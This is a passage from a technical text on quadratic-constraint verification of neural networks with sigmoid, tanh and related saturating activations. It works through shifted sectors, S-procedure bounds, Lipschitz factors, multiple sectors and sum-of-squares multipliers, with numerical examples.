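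Other slopes for the two lines do not help. Take any quadratic form q(x, y) = ax² + 2bxy + cy², with no linear or constant terms, and suppose that it is nonnegative at every point of the sigmoid's graph. When x is not zero, we can write r = y/x and take out a factor of x²:

q(x, y) = x²(a + 2br + cr²).

The bracket must therefore be nonnegative for every ratio r = σ(x)/x that occurs on the graph. For positive x, this ratio is continuous, grows without bound as x approaches 0 and tends to 0 as x grows, so it takes every positive value. Similarly, it takes every negative value for negative x. Only r = 0 is missing, and the bracket is also nonnegative there because it is continuous in r. So q is nonnegative wherever x is not zero and, by continuity, on the vertical axis too.

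A form that is nonnegative on the sigmoid's graph is thus nonnegative on the whole plane. It excludes no pair (x, y), so it doesn't help a verifier. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) states more generally that the matrix of a quadratic constraint must be indefinite, with eigenvalues of both signs, or the constraint holds trivially.

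Every line through the origin except the horizontal axis crosses the sigmoid's graph, so no wedge between two such lines can contain it. For tanh, the ratio y/x stays between 0 and 1, so lines through the origin with slopes outside that range meet the graph only at the origin.

The proof applies to one neuron at a time. A form that links two sigmoid neurons can be informative without any constant, since the coupled constraint

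(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ)/4 − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0

is just the slope restriction for two points of the same graph.

### The shifted constraint and its matrix

The remedy for a single neuron is to put the second point of the slope restriction at (0, 1/2), which is on the graph. This gives

(y − 1/2)(x/4 − y + 1/2) ≥ 0.

The sigmoid's graph lies between the horizontal line y = 1/2 and its tangent at x = 0, y = 1/2 + x/4. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) states this constraint and includes the shift in its definition of a sector, whose two lines pass through (0, φ(0)). Fazlyab and colleagues instead require φ(0) = 0 for a sector bound, so they list the sigmoid only as slope-restricted.

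Multiplied out, the constraint is

xy/4 − x/8 − y² + y − 1/4 ≥ 0,

and its matrix in terms of the vector (x, y, 1) is

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | 1/8 | −1/16 |
| **y** | 1/8 | −1 | 1/2 |
| **1** | −1/16 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

At x = 0, the left-hand side becomes −y² + y − 1/4 = −(y − 1/2)², which is nonnegative only if y = 1/2. Without the constant entry −1/4, it would be y(1 − y), and every output from 0 to 1 would satisfy the constraint. The linear entries are also needed. Setting the whole last row and column to zero leaves xy/4 − y² ≥ 0, the sector [0, 1/4] centred on the origin, which the sigmoid violates at x = 0.

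A general quadratic constraint on one neuron has six coefficients, for x², y², xy, x, y and 1, and a sector through the origin uses only the first three. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) search over all six numerically by fitting candidate inequalities to sampled points, then prove that each candidate holds on the whole interval of interest.

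The shifted constraint works in the S-procedure just as the tanh constraint did. Suppose that the pre-activation stays between −1 and 1. Then

1/16 − (y − 1/2)² = (1/16)(1 − x²) + 2(y − 1/2)(x/4 − y + 1/2) + (x/4 − y + 1/2)².

All three terms on the right are nonnegative, so the output lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The true limits are σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 and σ(1) ≈ 0.731.

The constraint is much looser for larger inputs, and Newton and Papachristodoulou call it very conservative. At x = 4 it allows any output from 0.5 to 1.5, although σ(4) is 0.982. The range constraint y(1 − y) ≥ 0 rules out outputs above 1, so it gives the tighter upper limit once x exceeds 2.

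The centre (0, 1/2) is also the sigmoid's point of symmetry, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). If (xⱼ, yⱼ) is on the graph, so is (−xⱼ, 1 − yⱼ). The coupled constraint with plus signs, which held for tanh because tanh is odd, therefore has a sigmoid version:

(yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)((xᵢ + xⱼ)/4 − (yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)) ≥ 0.

For pre-activations of 1 and −1, the version of the constraint with plus signs forces the two sigmoid outputs to add up to 1. This version needs the constant term, unlike the version with minus signs.

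### Rewriting a sigmoid network with tanh

A verifier can avoid the shift altogether by changing the network. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of σ(x) by e^(x/2) gives e^(x/2)/(e^(x/2) + e^(−x/2)), which is the same as

σ(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)tanh(x/2).

*Optimal Sobolev Approximation by Deterministic and Random Shallow Sigmoidal Networks* (2026) uses this identity to extend a result about tanh networks to sigmoid ones. For verification, the factors and the constant can go into the neighbouring weights and biases. Suppose that a layer computes h = σ(Wu + b) and that the next step computes Vh + c. With t = tanh((W/2)u + b/2), the layer's output is h = (1 + t)/2, entry by entry, and

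Vh + c = (V/2)t + c + (1/2)V**1**,

where **1** is the vector of ones. The incoming weights and biases are halved, the outgoing weights are halved, and the outgoing bias gains half of each row sum of V.

Here is the change for a layer of two neurons with one input u.

| | sigmoid form | tanh form |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron | y₁ = σ(4u + 2) | t₁ = tanh(2u + 1) |
| second neuron | y₂ = σ(−2u + 1) | t₂ = tanh(−u + 1/2) |
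| output | 6y₁ − 2y₂ + 1 | 3t₁ − t₂ + 3 |

The output bias rises from 1 to 3 because half the sum of the outgoing weights is (6 − 2)/2 = 2. The two forms agree at every input; at u = 0, for example, both give 4.823. In a deeper network, a weight matrix between two sigmoid layers is halved twice, once for the layer before it and once for the layer after it.

The rewriting makes the bounds neither tighter nor looser. Substituting x/2 for the input and 2y − 1 for the output in the tanh constraint gives

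(2y − 1)(x/2 − 2y + 1) = 4(y − 1/2)(x/4 − y + 1/2),

which is four times the shifted constraint, and a multiplier can absorb the 4. What the rewriting does provide is access to tools and constraints made for tanh. For example, Khalife and colleagues verified eight fitted constraints for tanh on the interval [−20, 20]. The same substitution turns each of them into a valid constraint for the sigmoid on [−40, 40].

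### Where the shift cancels and where it does not

A slope restriction constrains the difference between two outputs, which stays the same when 1/2 is subtracted from both: (y₁ − 1/2) − (y₂ − 1/2) = y₁ − y₂. This is why *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022) can treat tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU with one constraint on differences, and the constraint's matrix has no row for the constant. A Lipschitz bound for a sigmoid network therefore needs the right slope limits but no shift.

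A sector bound compares points on the graph with a fixed centre, so the sigmoid's value of 1/2 at zero has to appear in the bound. This value also affects a feedback loop's equilibrium. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) omits the biases of its controllers so that they do not shift the equilibrium. That is enough for tanh, but a sigmoid neuron without a bias still outputs 1/2 when its input is zero.

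The one-state system x(k + 1) = x(k)/2 − y(k) can rest at x = 0 if y = tanh(x). If y = σ(x), a system that starts at 0 moves to −1/2 in the first step, and the equilibrium is at about x = −0.675, where the neuron outputs 0.337. A stability proof then needs a sector centred on (−0.675, 0.337). Such a sector always exists, because the slope restriction holds between any two points of the graph, and one of them can be fixed at the equilibrium. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* finds the centres by passing the equilibrium state through the network, biases included. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) likewise measures every neuron from its steady-state value. Constants cancel from the resulting inequalities, but they still determine the steady state.

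### The cost of using [0, 1] for the sigmoid

Fazlyab and colleagues and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) list the sigmoid as slope-restricted in [0, 1], while Newton and Papachristodoulou use 1/4 as the upper limit. The interval [0, 1] is valid because it contains [0, 1/4], and it allows one statement to cover ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. But it makes the sigmoid's slope bound four times looser than necessary at every hidden layer.

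The factor is easiest to see in the product-of-norms bound. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its steps' Lipschitz constants, and a weight matrix's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For activations with Lipschitz constant 1, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses this to derive the bound ‖W¹‖·‖W²‖·…. With the sigmoid, each hidden layer also multiplies the bound by 1/4. Leaving these factors out makes the bound 64 times too large for three hidden layers and 4,096 times too large for six. If a verifier certifies a classifier by dividing the gap between the top two scores by a Lipschitz bound, the input change it can certify shrinks by the same factor.

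In the two-neuron example, the norms of the incoming and outgoing weights are √20 and √40. Their product is 28.3, and multiplying by the factor 1/4 gives 7.07. The tanh form has slope limit 1 but gives the same value, √5 × √10 = 7.07, because its halved weights already contain the factor. The function's steepest slope is about 6.42.

More refined methods do not recover the loss on their own. In LipSDP, the semidefinite programme for Lipschitz bounds, replacing [0, 1] by [0, 1/4] also improves the bound by exactly 4 per hidden layer. To see why, write Δz = 4Δy, so that

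Δy(Δx/4 − Δy) = (1/16)Δz(Δx − Δz).

In terms of Δz, the neuron has slope interval [0, 1], and the next weight matrix is divided by 4. The constraints have no constant terms, so they still hold when all the changes in a layer are scaled by the same factor, and that factor passes through to the output.

In a safety proof, the range constraint limits how much an overly large slope limit loosens the output bounds. With slope limit 1, the shifted sector allows outputs up to 1/2 + x for positive x, which exceeds 1 once x passes 1/2. For the earlier pre-activation range of −1 to 1, the sector and range constraints together allow outputs from 0 to 1, whereas the correct slope limit of 1/4 gives 1/4 to 3/4.

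### Scaled functions, soft-capping and Dynamic Tanh

The sigmoid is one member of the family φ(x) = γ·tanh(αx) + β. If γ and α are positive, the chain rule gives

φ′(x) = γα(1 − tanh²(αx)),

which lies between 0 and γα. The slope interval is therefore [0, γα], the centre is (0, β), and the outputs lie between β − γ and β + γ. The sector and range constraints are

(y − β)(γαx − (y − β)) ≥ 0 and γ² − (y − β)² ≥ 0.

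When all three parameters equal 1/2, these are the sigmoid's constraints. Adding a constant s inside the tanh, as in γ·tanh(αx + s) + β, moves the centre to (−s/α, β) without changing the slope limits or the range. *Edge-Centric Adaptive Neural Activation via Parametric Tanh Functions* (2026) puts a function of this kind, with four adjustable parameters, on each connection of a network.

Soft-capping smoothly limits a language model's raw scores, or logits, with the function c·tanh(z/c). This function has γ = c and α = 1/c, so γα = 1 for any c. The two caps that *Gemma 2* (2024) reports, 50 and 30, therefore give the same sector constraint, y(z − y) ≥ 0, and differ only in the range constraint, c² − y² ≥ 0. A soft cap can reduce the network's sensitivity but can never increase it. A bound based only on the slope limit does not account for this reduction. With c = 30, the slope is 0.90 at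 a score of 10, 0.42 at 30 and 0.005 at 100.

This change in slope affects methods that treat the model as locally linear. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effects of interventions on language models' hidden states with a first-order approximation. One prediction was off by a median of 28% on Gemma 2's two-label tasks, compared with 2.1–5.6% for models without a cap. Removing the cap while leaving the weights and hidden states unchanged eliminated most of the difference between Gemma 2 and the other models.

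Dynamic Tanh, a replacement for normalisation layers, has the form γ·tanh(αx) + β, with one α per layer and a separate γ and β for each channel (each position in the vector that the layer processes). *Transformers without Normalization* starts training from γ = 1, β = 0 and usually α = 0.5, which gives slopes in [0, 0.5]. For LLaMA-style language models, the best starting values of α were smaller in larger models, falling from 0.8 in the attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere at 7 billion parameters to 0.2 and 0.05 at 70 billion. Training changes all the parameters, so a verifier has to use the values from the trained network. If γα is negative in some channel, the slope interval there is [γα, 0].

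During training, α stayed close to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, which is roughly the factor a normalisation layer would apply. But α is fixed once training ends, which matters to a verifier because layer normalisation recomputes its factor for every input as 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. Layer normalisation's sensitivity can therefore reach 1/√ε, about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵, and each of its outputs depends on the whole input vector.

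The conversion between tanh and the sigmoid also sheds light on an experiment in the same paper. Replacing tanh by the sigmoid in these layers lowered the accuracy of an image classifier, ViT-B, from 82.5% to 81.6%, and the researchers suggest that tanh may do better because it is smooth and centred on zero. But

γσ(αx) + β = (γ/2)tanh(αx/2) + β + γ/2,

so with learnable γ, α and β the two layers can represent exactly the same functions. The gap must come from training. With the standard starting values, the sigmoid layer begins with its centre at 1/2 and a slope limit of 1/8, while the tanh layer begins at 0 with a limit of 1/2.

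*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the centre separately by adding to the tanh output a fixed constant that the learnable β could in principle cancel. A constant of 0.5 in either direction reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 81.9%, and with a constant of 2 training failed. So a shift can strongly affect whether a network trains even if it changes neither what a layer can represent nor how well we can bound it.

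### Other saturating functions

A centre, a slope interval and a range also describe other saturating functions. In the table, erf(x) is the error function, (2/√π) times the integral of e^(−t²) from 0 to x, and the distribution function Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The last column shows how far each function has flattened at x = 3.

| function | centre | slope interval | range | slope at x = 3 |
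|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | (0, 0) | [0, 1] | (−1, 1) | 0.0099 |
| arctan(x) | (0, 0) | [0, 1] | (−π/2, π/2) | 0.1000 |
| softsign, x/(1 + \|x\|) | (0, 0) | [0, 1] | (−1, 1) | 0.0625 |
| x/√(1 + x²) | (0, 0) | [0, 1] | (−1, 1) | 0.0316 |
| erf(x) | (0, 0) | [0, 2/√π], about [0, 1.128] | (−1, 1) | 0.0001 |
| σ(x) | (0, 1/2) | [0, 1/4] | (0, 1) | 0.0452 |
| Φ(x) | (0, 1/2) | [0, 1/√(2π)], about [0, 0.399] | (0, 1) | 0.0044 |

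Each slope interval comes from the activation's derivative, which is largest at x = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. For example, the derivative of arctan(x) is 1/(1 + x²), and the derivative of softsign is 1/(1 + |x|)².

The first four functions satisfy the same constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0, so a certificate that relies only on this constraint remains valid if we replace tanh with arctan, softsign or x/√(1 + x²) and keep the same weights. If the certificate also uses the range constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0, it does not carry over to arctan, whose outputs approach 1.57. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm, a simplified form of layer normalisation, and proposes an inverse-square-root function of the same type as x/√(1 + x²) to match normalisation's effect on outliers more closely.

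The error function is the only entry for which the usual interval [0, 1] is wrong. At x = 0.1 its value is 0.1125, which is above the line y = x, so y(x − y) is negative. This matters for Derf, the layer γ·erf(αx + s) + β that Chen and colleagues introduced as a successor to Dynamic Tanh. Its slope limit is 2γα/√π, about 13% higher than Dynamic Tanh's with the same γ and α, so a verifier that reused the tanh constants could certify a false bound. For Φ, which equals 1/2 + (1/2)erf(x/√2), halving the output and rescaling the input lower the slope limit to 0.399. Using [0, 1] is safe for Φ, but it loosens a product-of-norms bound by a factor of about 2.5 per layer.

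## What global bounds miss when a neuron saturates

The sector and slope bounds for tanh and the sigmoid hold for every pre-activation, but they don't capture that, for large inputs, the output never passes a fixed limit and the slope falls towards zero.

### The limit and the slope

The line y = x satisfies both tanh constraints, so a proof that uses only these constraints must also hold for a neuron that never saturates. If a tanh neuron receives pre-activations between −10 and 10, its output stays between −1 and 1, but no such proof can give an output bound below 10, because the line reaches 10.

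The sector constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 cannot impose a fixed limit on y because it has no constant or linear terms. If a pair (x, y) satisfies it, then so does (kx, ky) for every number k. The pair (1, 0.76) is on the graph of tanh, to two decimals, so (100, 76) also satisfies the constraint.

A function can have either property without the other. The odd function that equals ln(1 + x) for x ≥ 0 has slope 1/(1 + |x|), which tends to zero, but its output grows without limit and is 4.6 at x = 100. A second odd function is zero from x = 0 to x = 10, rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 at x = 11, and stays there. It has the same output limits as tanh, but its slope at x = 10.5 is 1, while the slope of tanh there is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Both functions satisfy the sector bound and the slope restriction [0, 1]. The range constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0 excludes only the first.

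Which of the two facts matters more depends on the property to be proved. The limit alone can make a bound on the output much tighter, but a Lipschitz bound needs the slope because it compares inputs that may be very close together. For the sigmoid, the range constraint implies that the output changes by at most 1, but the slope restriction gives a tighter bound whenever the input changes by less than 4. On inputs from 3 to 5, the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.0452, so the global slope limit of 1/4 is 5.5 times too large, and the range constraint does not correct it. Stability proofs for feedback loops contain the same overestimate.

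### One sigmoid neuron with inputs from 3 to 5

Let y = σ(x), and let x lie between 3 and 5. The true output lies between σ(3) ≈ 0.9526 and σ(5) ≈ 0.9933. A verifier that uses the shifted sector has two inequalities to work with:

(y − 1/2)(x/4 − y + 1/2) ≥ 0 and (x − 3)(5 − x) ≥ 0.

The pairs that satisfy both fill the area between the lines y = 1/2 and y = 1/2 + x/4, from x = 3 to x = 5. Its highest point is (5, 7/4), so no proof can give an upper bound below 7/4. To see whether the S-procedure reaches 7/4, give the input constraint the weight λ and the sector the weight μ. The remainder

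7/4 − y − λ(x − 3)(5 − x) − μ(y − 1/2)(x/4 − y + 1/2)

must be nonnegative everywhere. It is zero at (5, 7/4), so that point has to be a minimum, where both derivatives vanish. The derivative in y there is −1 + 5μ/4, which gives μ = 4/5. The derivative in x is 2λ − 5μ/16, which gives λ = 1/8. With these weights the remainder is

(1/8)(x − 5)² − (1/5)(x − 5)(y − 7/4) + (4/5)(y − 7/4)².

This is never negative, because (1/5)² is smaller than 4 · (1/8) · (4/5). The S-procedure therefore proves y ≤ 7/4.

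For the lower end, the weights are 1/64 and 1:

y − 31/64 = (1/64)(x − 3)(5 − x) + (y − 1/2)(x/4 − y + 1/2) + (y − 1/2 − (x − 4)/8)².

All three terms on the right are nonnegative, so y ≥ 31/64, or about 0.484. The proved interval, [31/64, 7/4], is 31 times as wide as the true one.

### Why the lower end falls below 1/2

Every pair that satisfies both constraints has y ≥ 1/2, so the missing 1/64 must come from the way the S-procedure combines them. The sector consists of two wedges that meet at (0, 1/2), with y at least 1/2 in the right-hand wedge and at most 1/2 in the left-hand one. Since x is positive, the left-hand wedge can be discarded, but the S-procedure has no step that does this because it adds the constraints with the same weights at every point.

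As a result, anything it proves also holds for mixtures of pairs that satisfy the constraints only on average. Here is such a mixture.

| pair (x, y) | share of the mixture | value of the sector expression | value of the input expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5/8) | 7/16 | 9/64 | 0 |
| (3, 3/8) | 9/16 | −7/64 | 0 |
| average | | 0 | 0 |

The second pair violates the sector constraint, but the first offsets the violation exactly in the weighted average. The average output is (7/16)(5/8) + (9/16)(3/8) = 31/64. Suppose the S-procedure proves y ≥ t for some t. Then y − t equals a weighted sum of the constraints plus a nonnegative remainder, for all x and y. Averaging both sides over the mixture gives 31/64 − t on the left and a nonnegative number on the right, so t cannot exceed 31/64.

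### Adding the range constraint

The sigmoid's range constraint is y(1 − y) ≥ 0. Since

1 − y = y(1 − y) + (1 − y)²,

it lowers the upper bound from 7/4 to 1. The lower bound stays at 31/64, because both pairs in the mixture have outputs between 0 and 1. The interval is now [0.484, 1], still about 13 times as wide as the true one.

The three constraints also don't determine how close a neuron's output is to its limit. The pair (4, 1/2) satisfies all of them, although a sigmoid neuron with pre-activation 4 outputs about 0.98. The range constraint only keeps the output between 0 and 1.

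Fazlyab and colleagues state range constraints for all the neurons at once. If neuron i has outputs between lᵢ and uᵢ, and D is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative weights dᵢ, their constraint amounts to

2d₁(y₁ − l₁)(u₁ − y₁) + 2d₂(y₂ − l₂)(u₂ − y₂) + … ≥ 0.

In matrix form, the block for the outputs is −2D, the column that links the outputs to the constant 1 is D(l + u), and the corner entry is −2lᵀDu. For the sigmoid, the corner entry is zero. For tanh, the linking column is zero and the corner entry is twice the sum of the weights. They use the same formula for a box of possible network inputs, and here they apply it to the neurons' outputs. They add it because the sector and slope inequalities do not capture the output limits and can become "too conservative" without them. Each neuron has its own lᵢ and uᵢ, so the formula also accepts tighter limits than the activation's general ones if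 a verifier has them.

Writing the limits as the product y(1 − y) ≥ 0 is better than listing y ≥ 0 and 1 − y ≥ 0 separately. The product implies both linear inequalities, through the identity above and y = y(1 − y) + y², but the S-procedure cannot derive the product from them. For example, an equal mixture of y = −10 and y = 11 has an average of 1/2, which satisfies both linear inequalities, but y(1 − y) is −110 at both values. The input limits are written as a product, (x − 3)(5 − x) ≥ 0, for the same reason.

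### A sector centred in the saturated region

The slope restriction allows a sector to have its centre at any point of the graph. For a neuron with inputs between 3 and 5, a natural choice is (3, c) with c = σ(3) ≈ 0.9526. The slope interval [0, 1/4] is valid there, but the upper slope can be smaller, because no line from this centre to another point of the graph is as steep as the curve at x = 0. The steepest such line touches the curve at a point a where

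σ′(a) = (σ(3) − σ(a))/(3 − a).

Newton and Papachristodoulou use this tangent condition for their sectors. Its numerical solution is a ≈ −1.26, and the slope is about 0.1717. Rounded up to stay valid, it gives

(y − c)(0.172(x − 3) − (y − c)) ≥ 0.

Like the shifted sector, this constraint holds for every x. For inputs above 3, it requires y ≥ c, which is the true lower limit.

The S-procedure again loses something. With v = y − c,

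v + 0.043 = 0.043(x − 3)(5 − x) + (1/0.172)[v(0.172(x − 3) − v) + (v − 0.086(x − 4))²],

so the proved bound is c − 0.043, or about 0.910. The shifted sector and the range constraint cannot improve it. A mixture of three parts (3, c − 0.086) and one part (5, c + 0.086) satisfies all the constraints on average, and its average output is c − 0.043. Even so, the proved interval shrinks from [0.484, 1] to [0.910, 1]. Its width is now about 2.2 times the true width.

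The same formula gives both lower bounds. Suppose a sector has slopes between 0 and m, and its centre is at the left end of the input interval or further left. If the interval has half-width h and its midpoint is a distance d from the centre, the S-procedure's bound is mh²/(4d) below the centre's height. For the shifted sector, m = 1/4, h = 1 and d = 4, which gives 1/64. For the new sector, m = 0.172 and d = 1, which gives 0.043. A centre closer to the interval is higher up the curve, but the bound is further below it. In this example, the gain in height is much larger than the extra drop.

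The new sector is valid for all inputs but useful only for some. If the neuron's inputs lie between −5 and −3, the sector allows every output from 0 to 0.95, while the shifted sector and the range constraint limit the output to between 0 and 1/2. A centre too far out also gives a loose bound. From (8, σ(8)), the steepest line to the curve has slope 0.088, and at x = 3 the sector guarantees only y ≥ 0.56. A centre too close to zero loosens the bound less. For inputs between 8 and 10, the sector centred at 3 still guarantees y ≥ 0.945, compared with a true minimum of 0.9997.

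Choosing a good centre therefore requires at least a rough estimate of the neuron's input range. This range depends on the weights, the biases and the set of network inputs, and it differs from neuron to neuron. Interval arithmetic can bound the range, and the verifier can then also use constraints that hold only within those bounds.

The new constraint is also sensitive to rounding in c. At x = 3 it reduces to −(y − c)² ≥ 0, which holds only if y = c. With c rounded to 0.9526, the true pair (3, σ(3)) violates it. Adding a small constant such as 10⁻⁸ to the left-hand side makes the rounded constraint valid again. The shifted sector avoids the problem because its centre, (0, 1/2), is exact.

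### Several sectors at once

If a neuron's operating range is unknown, a verifier can use several sectors, with their weights set by the solver. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest this for activations other than ReLU. A few extra inequalities describe ReLU exactly because its graph runs along the boundary of its sector, but the tanh curve does not lie on the boundary of any sector. Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate the method with three intersecting sectors around the tanh curve and call the result a substantially better approximation.

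The table shows three sectors for the sigmoid, centred at x = −3, 0 and 3. The sector at −3 is the mirror image of the one at 3.

| x | σ(x) | outputs allowed by the sector at 0 and the range | outputs allowed by all three sectors and the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.609 to 0.735 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.781 to 0.907 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.953 |
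| 4 | 0.982 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.953 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.953 to 1 |

The gain is large from x = 2 onwards, partly because of the sector at −3. At x = 2, that sector gives the upper limit of 0.907, and the sector at 3 gives the lower limit of 0.781.

Newton and Papachristodoulou use two sectors, centred at xₘ and −xₘ, where the user chooses xₘ. The upper line of the right-hand sector is the tangent described above. The lower line runs from the centre to the point of the graph at the largest input the neuron can receive, so it depends on a known input interval. As that largest input grows, the line approaches the horizontal, and the construction approaches the global sector used here. They attribute the benefit to the curve's inflection point at x = 0, where it changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. Two sectors can follow both bends, but using them doubles the number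 of inequalities.

Global sectors centred only at −3 and 3, with none at 0, allow outputs from 0.437 to 0.563 at x = 0, so they are a poor choice for neurons that stay near zero. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, recommend two overlapping sectors mainly when the known limits on a neuron are wide, and otherwise a single sector fitted to those limits.

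### Curved constraints

The boundary of a sector is a pair of straight lines, but the boundary of a general quadratic constraint can be a curve, such as a hyperbola. The sigmoid has a simple constraint of this kind that holds for every input. Since eˣ ≥ 1 + x,

(2 + x)σ(x) − (1 + x) = σ(x)(1 − (1 + x)e⁻ˣ) ≥ 0.

The sigmoid's graph satisfies (2 + x)y − (1 + x) ≥ 0, which is quadratic because of the term xy. For x above −2, this gives y ≥ (1 + x)/(2 + x), so y is bounded below by a hyperbola that rises towards 1. By symmetry, xy − 2y + 1 ≥ 0 also holds, which forces y towards 0 as x becomes more negative.

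The line y = 1/2 + x/4, the sigmoid's counterpart of y = x, also satisfies the first of these constraints, because the left-hand side equals x²/4 on it. The range constraint excludes the line where |x| > 2. The two constraints force the output to level off near 1 only when they are used together.

For inputs between 3 and 5, the hyperbola allows no output below 4/5. The S-procedure proves a little less:

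y − 3/4 = (1/20)(x − 3)(5 − x) + (1/5)((2 + x)y − 1 − x) + (1/5)y(1 − y) + (1/5)(1 − y + (x − 4)/2)².

The hyperbola raises the lower bound from 0.484 to 0.75 without requiring a choice of centre, but it approaches its limit slowly. It allows a gap of 1/(2 + x) between the output and 1, while the true gap shrinks roughly like e⁻ˣ. At x = 10, the allowed gap is 0.083 and the true gap is about 0.00005.

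Khalife and colleagues fit curved constraints to tanh too. They divide the left half of the graph into four overlapping pieces. The pieces from −4 to −1.5 and from −2 to 0 give upper bounds on the curve, and those from −2 to −0.7 and from −1.2 to −0.5 give lower bounds. For each piece, they look for a quadratic that is positive at the sample points on the graph and negative at chosen points off it. Reflection doubles the four constraints to eight, and 1 − y² ≥ 0 is the ninth.

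The proof replaces tanh with degree-seven polynomials on eight subintervals between −6 and 6, with a proven limit on the error, and with constants outside that range. It then shows that each fitted quadratic is nonnegative throughout the thin band around each replacement. The result holds for pre-activations from −20 to 20, so a verifier must first confirm that every neuron's pre-activation stays within that interval.

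### Polynomial multipliers and polynomial constraints

Better constraints shrink the region of allowed pairs but do not remove the loss in the weighted sum, which was 1/64 in the first calculation and 0.043 with the new centre. Newton and Papachristodoulou reduce this loss by replacing the constant multipliers in the sum with polynomials in x and y. Each polynomial is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The remainder must also be a sum of squares, which a semidefinite programme can check.

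The theory behind this is the Positivstellensatz, a theorem about sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. If such a set is empty, an algebraic identity of a certain form proves it. The S-procedure is the special case with constant weights. Raising the degree of the weights gives a sequence of tests that can become more accurate and never less. The general form also allows products of constraints, but the published version of the paper doesn't use them.

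The sigmoid neuron shows the effect. Write s = x − 4 and w = y − 1/2, so that the input constraint is 1 − s² ≥ 0 and the shifted sector is w(1 + s/4 − w) ≥ 0. Give the sector the weight 1 − s/4 + s²/16, which is larger at x = 3 than at x = 5. In the mixture that limited the S-procedure, the violation at x = 3 now counts for more than the compensation at x = 5, and the average becomes negative. The mixture no longer stands in the way. A full certificate is

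w + 1/768 = [(1 + s²)/768](1 − s²) + (1 − s/4 + s²/16)·w(1 + s/4 − w) + (1 − s/8)²w² + (3s²/64)(w − s/6)².

The lower bound improves from 1/2 − 1/64 to 1/2 − 1/768, or about 0.4987. Because the two constraints keep x and y bounded, higher-degree weights can bring it as close to 1/2 as we like. No weights can bring it above 1/2, since the pair (4, 1/2) satisfies both constraints. For this neuron, a well-placed sector raises the bound by more than 0.4, compared with less than 0.016 for polynomial weights.

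The constraints themselves can also have a higher degree. Newton and Papachristodoulou accept any set of polynomial inequalities and equations as a description of the activation. For some saturating functions such a description is exact. The graph of x/√(1 + x²) consists of precisely the pairs that satisfy

y²(1 + x²) = x² and xy ≥ 0.

These two conditions capture both the limit on the output and the vanishing slope. Tanh has no exact description of this kind because it is built from exponentials. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) instead construct functions that approximate tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and that polynomial conditions describe exactly. A stability proof for a controller with the approximation does not automatically cover the same controller with tanh. The engineer has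 to either run the approximation in the real controller or use a polynomial region that contains the graph of tanh, which makes the description somewhat loose again.

### Tightness against the number of multipliers

The next table shows the results for the sigmoid neuron with inputs between 3 and 5. The last column gives the number of multipliers for the activation, not including the one for the input limits.

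| constraints on the activation | outputs that they allow | bounds that the S-procedure proves | multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| shifted sector | 0.5 to 1.75 | 0.484 to 1.75 | 1 |
| shifted sector, range | 0.5 to 1 | 0.484 to 1 | 2 |
| shifted sector, range, hyperbola | 0.8 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 3 |
| range, sector centred at (3, σ(3)) | 0.953 to 1 | 0.910 to 1 | 2 |

An extra constraint never loosens the result, because the solver can set its multiplier to zero, but it adds an unknown for every neuron. In the quadrotor controller with 128 tanh neurons, a sector and a range constraint need 256 multipliers, three sectors and a range constraint need 512, and the nine constraints of Khalife and colleagues need 1,152. The coupled constraints between neurons are far more numerous. All these constraints are quadratic, so the matrix in the semidefinite programme keeps its 146 rows. In tests by Khalife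 and colleagues, using two multipliers per neuron instead of nine made the output intervals 39–95% wider and cut computing time by 40–95%.

Polynomial multipliers enlarge the matrix itself. With multipliers of degree two, it needs a row for every product of up to two variables, which makes 10,731 rows for the quadrotor controller's 145 variables. Newton and Papachristodoulou avoid a single large matrix by splitting the problem into overlapping blocks, each with two neighbouring layers. They give up the slope constraints between neurons, because constraints between distant layers would destroy the block structure. The splitting works best for deep, narrow networks, because two neighbouring layers of 64 neurons still produce 8,385 products if the verifier keeps them all. Even for a tanh network with 12 layers of five neurons, the solving time rose from 2 seconds with constant multipliers to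 462 seconds with multipliers of degree two.

The range constraint takes little computation and needs no knowledge of the neuron, but it is not always worth the extra multiplier. If a sigmoid neuron's inputs stay between −1/2 and 1/2, the shifted sector already keeps the output between 0.375 and 0.625, so the limits 0 and 1 don't tighten the region. For the saturated neuron, the last row of the table has tighter bounds than the row above it, with one fewer multiplier, because its sector was placed based on the input interval.

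## Bounds for a known input interval

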